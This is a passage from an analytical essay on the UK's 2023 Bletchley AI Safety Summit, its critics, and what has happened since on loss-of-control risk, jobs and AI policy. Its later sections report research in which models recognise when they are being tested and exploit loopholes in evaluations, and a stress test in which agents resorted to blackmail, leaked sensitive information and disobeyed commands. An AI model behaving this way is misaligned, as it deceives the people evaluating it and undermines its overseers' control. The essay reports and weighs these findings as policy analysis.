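The summit is more open to this criticism, because the government had announced that it would concentrate on misuse and loss of control. Officials defended this choice in the government's introduction to the meeting, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that they did not wish to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but thought these were best dealt with through existing efforts, such as those of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process, and Britain's own white paper on regulation. They argued that the newer dangers needed an urgent international conversation. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, credited the government with being precise about the summit's scope and explaining how it fitted in with these other talks.

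Wheeler told the Science Media Centre that nobody could cover every safety issue at a two-day summit. Alina Patelli, a computer scientist at Aston University, thought the government was wise to limit the summit to five objectives and 100 participants so that the conversation stayed productive.

A short meeting needs a narrow subject, but choosing this one requires a further reason. Wheeler's was that the regulatory problems at the frontier had emerged suddenly after relative neglect, and countries had to tackle them together. Her one misgiving was about the switch from "foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks, to "frontier" models. She thought the switch would make it harder to regulate models already in use, and might let a capable model escape restrictions as soon as someone built a better one.

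The government's division of labour depended on work going on elsewhere, and much of that work was unfinished. When the summit opened, ministers had not yet responded to the consultation on their own white paper, and the Council of Europe was still negotiating its treaty on AI. Someone whom an algorithm had wrongly accused of fraud could reasonably suspect that the government was putting off dealing with such harms.

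The summit was slightly broader than planned. One of the four roundtables on risk, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, dealt with AI's effects on society. The notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) apply "existential" to threats to democracy, human rights and equality, much as Harris had. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and noted that governments could do both. They still recognised misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing. The critics' concerns were therefore discussed at Bletchley but did not displace the government's priorities.

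### Who was heard

The signatories of the open letter also complained, in the text the TUC published, that civil society's involvement had been "selective and limited". The TUC's assistant general secretary, Kate Bell, said employers were already using AI to help decide whom to hire and fire, yet unions had no proper representation at the summit. She did not want the future of AI left to "tech bros and politicians". Andrew Pakes of the union Prospect made the same complaint in response to Sunak's speech. He warned that AI could worsen prejudice in recruitment and disciplinary cases, and that no review of AI law would be effective unless the government consulted the workers affected.

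The unions had a claim based on knowledge as well as fairness, because their members see what happens when a manager relies on a bad score, which a laboratory test of the model may never reveal. Some of those who did get into the summit agreed. In CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), seven organisations and five individual participants called for governments to examine AI where people use it, for research free of industry influence, and for regulation of current harms. The organisations included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, but also the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, so the criticism did not come only from people who thought such risks imaginary.

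The twelve admitted that they were "a limited few" who could not speak for all the communities affected, especially those outside richer countries. Their presence weakens the letter's description of the summit as a "closed door event", and "selective and limited" was the more accurate complaint. AI Now signed the letter and also took part in the summit.

The government answered that it had consulted far beyond the guest list. Its summary of those consultations, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), reports 24 events with hundreds of participants, and ministers attended most of them. Participants raised bias, deepfakes, disinformation and the effect on jobs, so officials did hear about the harms in the open letter. But the summary mentions chief executives, venture capital firms, think tanks and charities, and no trade unions. Commenting beforehand was also worth less than a seat at the summit, where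 companies agreed a plan for safety testing with governments.

Several critics went further and said the companies had set the agenda. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group accused the government of letting businesses that profit from AI set it. Cook saw their influence in the government's messaging, and Carissa Véliz found the speech "curiously similar" to the views of big technology firms.

GO-Science had some of the same suspicions. It wrote in Annex A that AI companies needed people to believe their models were powerful, because that belief attracts investors, and that large numbers of users supply valuable data. It judged these incentives "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". Independent experts could not easily check those statements because they generally could not see the models' inner workings. GO-Science also worried that the makers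 of a few closed models would have too much influence over their own regulation. Officials who were simply repeating the industry's views would probably not have published these concerns.

The acknowledgements in Annex A give the critics more support. Of the 50 people GO-Science thanked by name, seven worked for Google DeepMind and none for a trade union or a civil liberties group. Companies clearly had good access to the officials who wrote about them. Yet GO-Science also consulted sceptics, including Lionel Tarassenko and Brooks, and people in the industry disagreed with each other. Brooks worked for an AI company, and he wanted less emphasis on frontier risks and more on competition, which would presumably help smaller firms like his. A commercial motive is a good reason to check a prediction independently, but it does not show that the prediction is wrong.

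### Whether the danger was credible

Some critics rejected the extreme risk itself. Matthias Holweg told the University of Oxford that existential fears were "misplaced" because AI was several key stages of development away from being that powerful and had no credible path to sentience. He thought the real danger was systems that decide who gets access to finance or education and might carry existing biases into the future unnoticed.

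Holweg and the government agreed about the state of the technology in 2023, since the department had also written that current capabilities posed no significant risk of a loss of control. The main paper describes two routes to a loss of control, and neither requires a sentient system.

Tarassenko's objection, that extrapolation without data is often no better than chance, is harder to answer. The department did have data showing that language models get steadily better at predicting the next word with more computing power and training data, a trend that had held over many orders of magnitude. But the department admitted that nobody could reliably predict which specific abilities a larger model would gain. A loss of control would depend on specific abilities, such as evading shutdown, so the trend is little help in forecasting it.

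Tarassenko did not dismiss long-term risks. He thought that studying today's failures could produce strategies for later ones, and he was willing to consider regulation if robotaxi companies refused to share their data. Governments can also respond to his objection by testing each new model for abilities relevant to long-term risks, instead of extrapolating.

The largest show of disbelief came from BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, responded to Sunak's speech by citing an open letter with over 1,300 signatories. The signatories, who included company founders and academics, said that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and would be "a transformative force for good" if people got the critical decisions right. The letter predated the government's papers. BCS (2023) invited signatures from 7 June, and Fortune (2023) reported the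 letter's publication in July, with more than 1,370 names.

That condition weakens the denial. If a good outcome depends on the right decisions, the wrong ones could lead to a bad outcome, and the letter contains no argument that the damage would stop short of catastrophe. The number of signatures shows that many professionals were unconvinced by the danger, just as the hundreds of signatures on the extinction statement show that many experts took it seriously, but neither list measures the risk. Parmar went on to recommend that licensed professionals develop and manage AI, a reform in which a professional body has its own interest.

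Maria Liakata, a professor of language processing at Queen Mary University of London whom GO-Science had consulted, took a more moderate view. She told the Science Media Centre that AI was far more likely to disrupt jobs than superintelligent systems were to drive humanity to extinction. Her view was consistent with Sunak's warning, which did not depend on the extreme case being likely.

The Bletchley roundtable on loss of control, led by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, took a view of the facts close to that of the moderate sceptics. According to the published notes, current models posed no existential risk, and it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. The notes also repeat, almost word for word, Annex A's finding that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat. The policy suggestion that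 followed, that governments might restrict or even pause some frontier development while researchers worked on safety, was much bolder than anything in Sunak's speech.

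## Evidence on distraction and loss of control since 2023

Mike Cook offered no evidence that warnings about terrorism and extinction distract people from what AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, have since tested the idea in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

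One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great the impact would be.

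If Cook was right, people who read headlines about existential threats should have become less concerned about immediate harms. The table shows the effect of those headlines in points on the rating scale.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
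| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The headlines made participants think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, but when the same question used a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after the correction. Concern about immediate harms mostly did not change. In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

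The 0.42-point fall in May is the only result in the table that supports Cook. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. With 69 hypotheses registered across the three experiments, one such result by chance is unsurprising. But the June participants were all American, so the failure to repeat the result is weak evidence about British readers, the people Sunak was addressing.

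In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants could rate every risk highly, whereas a minister has a limited budget and staff. An official might remain as worried as ever about biased algorithms and still spend the week on biological weapons. A survey also cannot show whom a government invites to advise it or which researchers it funds. Finally, five headlines are much less exposure than months of speeches and news coverage.

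The claim that talk of existential risk distracts institutions needs different evidence. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the critics' argument that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and draws companies' and politicians' attention to future AI. To support the claim, critics would have to show that each of these things happened, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that work on present harms suffered as a result.

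The philosophers thought there was no evidence of a causal link between alarm about AI and investment in it. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm. One of them, Risto Uuk, is not neutral, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but it is still fair to ask for evidence of causation.

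### What changed inside the government

The most detailed evidence about Whitehall is in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), published three months after the summit. The committee heard from 41 expert witnesses and traced how the government's priorities changed during 2023.

In April 2023 ministers funded a Foundation Model Taskforce meant to build up British AI and encourage its safe adoption. In July they disbanded the AI Council, which had advised on the growth and use of AI since 2019. In September they renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, gave it a board of advisers from AI research and national security, and disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, and its earlier work on public services and British capability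 had gone back to the department.

The committee concluded that attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". Dame Wendy Hall, a Southampton computer scientist, told the peers that the government had pivoted into a "tunnel of safety and security risks". The budgets partly support her view. The institute was to have about £400 million by the end of the decade, while the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme on bias, had £400,000. The comparison is crude, because most of the institute's first budget was for capital spending and the government also paid for university research on responsible AI, but adjusting for these differences is unlikely to close the gap.

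The peers went beyond the open letter, worrying at least as much that Britain would miss commercial opportunities. Hall thought priorities including skills and industry's adoption of AI were slipping. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the peers that the work had stayed balanced even though the rhetoric had changed. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, admitted that the "tone" had veered between innovation and risk, but said ministers had disbanded the two advisory bodies for the sake of agility.

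The committee thought it almost certain that no existential risk would materialise within three years, and highly likely that none would within a decade. It called wider concerns exaggerated and wrote that they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". To support the view that these concerns were already a distraction, it cited the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a lawyer at Clifford Chance. Critics had accused AI companies of profiting from warnings about extinction, but Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI and could profit from dismissing those warnings.

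The committee nevertheless wanted more done about catastrophes short of extinction, which it defined as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in damage. It thought these unlikely within three years, but McLean confirmed that nobody had agreed on the warning signs. It recommended compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models and called reliance on a few companies' voluntary promises "naïve". The committee evidently did not think that taking extreme dangers seriously meant ignoring other risks.

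Talk of extreme risk probably contributed to the changes of 2023. Ministers made most of them in the months after the experts' statement on extinction, and said they had renamed the taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. National security also mattered. Ian Hogarth, who ran the taskforce, told the committee that the security problems were urgent and had to come before the opportunities. But governments did not have to narrow their interests in response to the alarm. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed four days after Sunak's speech, dealt with bias, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models.

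### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary in a Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Sunak had promised that it would examine every sort of risk, including bias, and an official had told the Lords committee that it would look at societal harms and involve professional ethicists.

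Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, its chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If so, the institute had done little to fulfil the promise about bias. Michael Rovatsos had predicted in 2023 that it would focus narrowly on national security threats and work closely with dominant companies. The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

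Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute interpreted the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence. It warned that the models' weaknesses to cyberattack could then endanger national security.

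In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations use AI responsibly. Government work on bias therefore continued, but no longer in the best-funded body.

Kyle's decision to narrow the institute is weak evidence that fear of extinction distracts from present harms. His main reasons were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, crime and economic growth. He also created a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including the production of child sexual abuse images, which is a serious present harm. Risks from the models themselves came near the end of his letter. The announcement came within days of Britain declining to sign a statement centred on inclusivity and sustainability at a summit in Paris. Security and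 growth explain the decision better than existential risk does, although the institute's existing focus on dangerous capabilities may have made it easier to narrow.

### Whether losing control is still hypothetical

The department had called a catastrophic loss of control hypothetical partly because the AI agents of 2023 performed poorly. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it plan and carry out a series of actions, for example with a web browser. The UK Government wrote in the main paper that agents "often get stuck in loops and cannot self-correct". They could look things up online or play Minecraft, but failed at most tasks. GO-Science wrote in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* that agents would need better reasoning, planning, memory and self-correction before they could do more than basic work without human oversight.

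AI agents have improved a great deal. Claude Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which requires the kind of sustained work that agents failed at in 2023.

An agent can complete long tasks without being able, or disposed, to escape control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found in February that existing systems still lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary. Models could increasingly tell a test from real use, and some exploited loopholes in evaluations. This is a particular problem for Sunak's policy of testing first and legislating later, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

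In an interview with Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, likewise found that models had improved at some of the abilities they would need to evade human control. The institute also found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had tested.

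There is also some evidence about how models are disposed to behave. The House of Lords Library described an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which AI agents had harmless business goals inside a fictional company. Under pressure, some models resorted to blackmail, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. The experiment was a stress test, so it shows that models can behave this way but not how often they would in ordinary use.

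The library prepared its briefing for a debate in January 2026, prompted by a warning from Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5. He had said that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", but that Britain needed to think about autonomous systems that might evade human control, a subject Annex B had left out in 2023.

Much less has changed on the other route to losing control, in which people gradually hand over decisions until they cannot take them back. The DRCF, a group of British regulators, wrote in *The Future of Agentic AI* that most agents in use needed close supervision and handled only tasks with a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim.

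A catastrophic loss of control remains hypothetical, and experts still disagree about it. But researchers have now observed several of the abilities and behaviours that might lead to one, and the main paper is out of date on these precursors.

### The prediction about scaling

Harish Tayyar Madabushi thought the danger was remote because, as he told the Science Media Centre in 2023, "merely continuing to increase model size" was unlikely to give language models emergent reasoning abilities. He also doubted that more scaling would stop models from producing plausible falsehoods (hallucinations) or remove the need for carefully worded prompts.

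Language models have since become much better at reasoning through unfamiliar problems. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Such work is hard to explain as memory, fluency and imitation of a few examples.

This does not strictly refute a prediction about size, because developers also trained models to work through problems in stages, rewarded them for correct answers, and gave them more computing time before answering. The main paper had warned that better tools, prompts and training data could add abilities cheaply, without a larger model. Tayyar Madabushi may have been right that size alone would not be enough, but his reassurance about hidden dangerous abilities would hold only if every other route to reasoning failed too.

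### A present harm that may be growing

Evidence has also emerged on one of the critics' concerns, jobs, which the main paper covered only briefly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University, found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

The Stanford study did not find a general loss of jobs, since employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. AI may not explain the whole decline among young workers either. The decline is still a reason to take the TUC's complaint seriously. Counts of workers dismissed by an algorithm may miss young people who cannot get a first job, and laboratory tests of frontier models will not detect the problem.

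### Gill's test, three years on

Gill ended his comment on the speech with a three-year test, which ran until October 2026. Sunak could say his gamble had paid off if by then the UK was at the forefront of an international network and secretariat modelled on the IPCC, and was setting the global agenda. Gill doubted that Britain could lead for long alongside the United States, the European Union and China, or that a prime minister near the end of his term had the stature to start the effort.

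The expert report is the strongest point in Sunak's favour. It outlasted his government, which lost office in July 2024, and reached its second full edition in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues worked with an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, and the AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat. The findings went to a summit in India in February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

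Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas the AI experts had full discretion over what their report said. This lets them publish quickly in a field that changes every few months, but it also means no government has committed itself to their conclusions.

Other countries, including the United States, Japan and Singapore, also founded institutes modelled on Britain's. In November 2024 the institutes met for the first time as an international network, in San Francisco. Britain does not set the network's agenda alone. In July 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* set out an international research programme that included ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The UN has created a scientific panel on AI, which could also be considered the field's equivalent of the IPCC.

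Britain has made the least progress on AI legislation at home. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library reported that the country still had no legislation specific to AI. The government had also said it would put the institute on a statutory footing but had not published a bill. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, told MPs in December 2025 that she was considering action in specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill".

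Labour ministers have nevertheless continued to treat loss of control as a serious subject. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, said in December 2025 that it "warrants close attention". The government had also commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to study how to respond if people lost control of an AI system. According to the House of Lords Library, RAND recommended in July 2025 that governments and developers agree on how to define and detect such incidents, and that governments consider making reporting compulsory.

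Britain's international commitments on the subject are no more binding than its domestic ones. The AI safety declarations it signed at Bletchley in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 have no statutory force.
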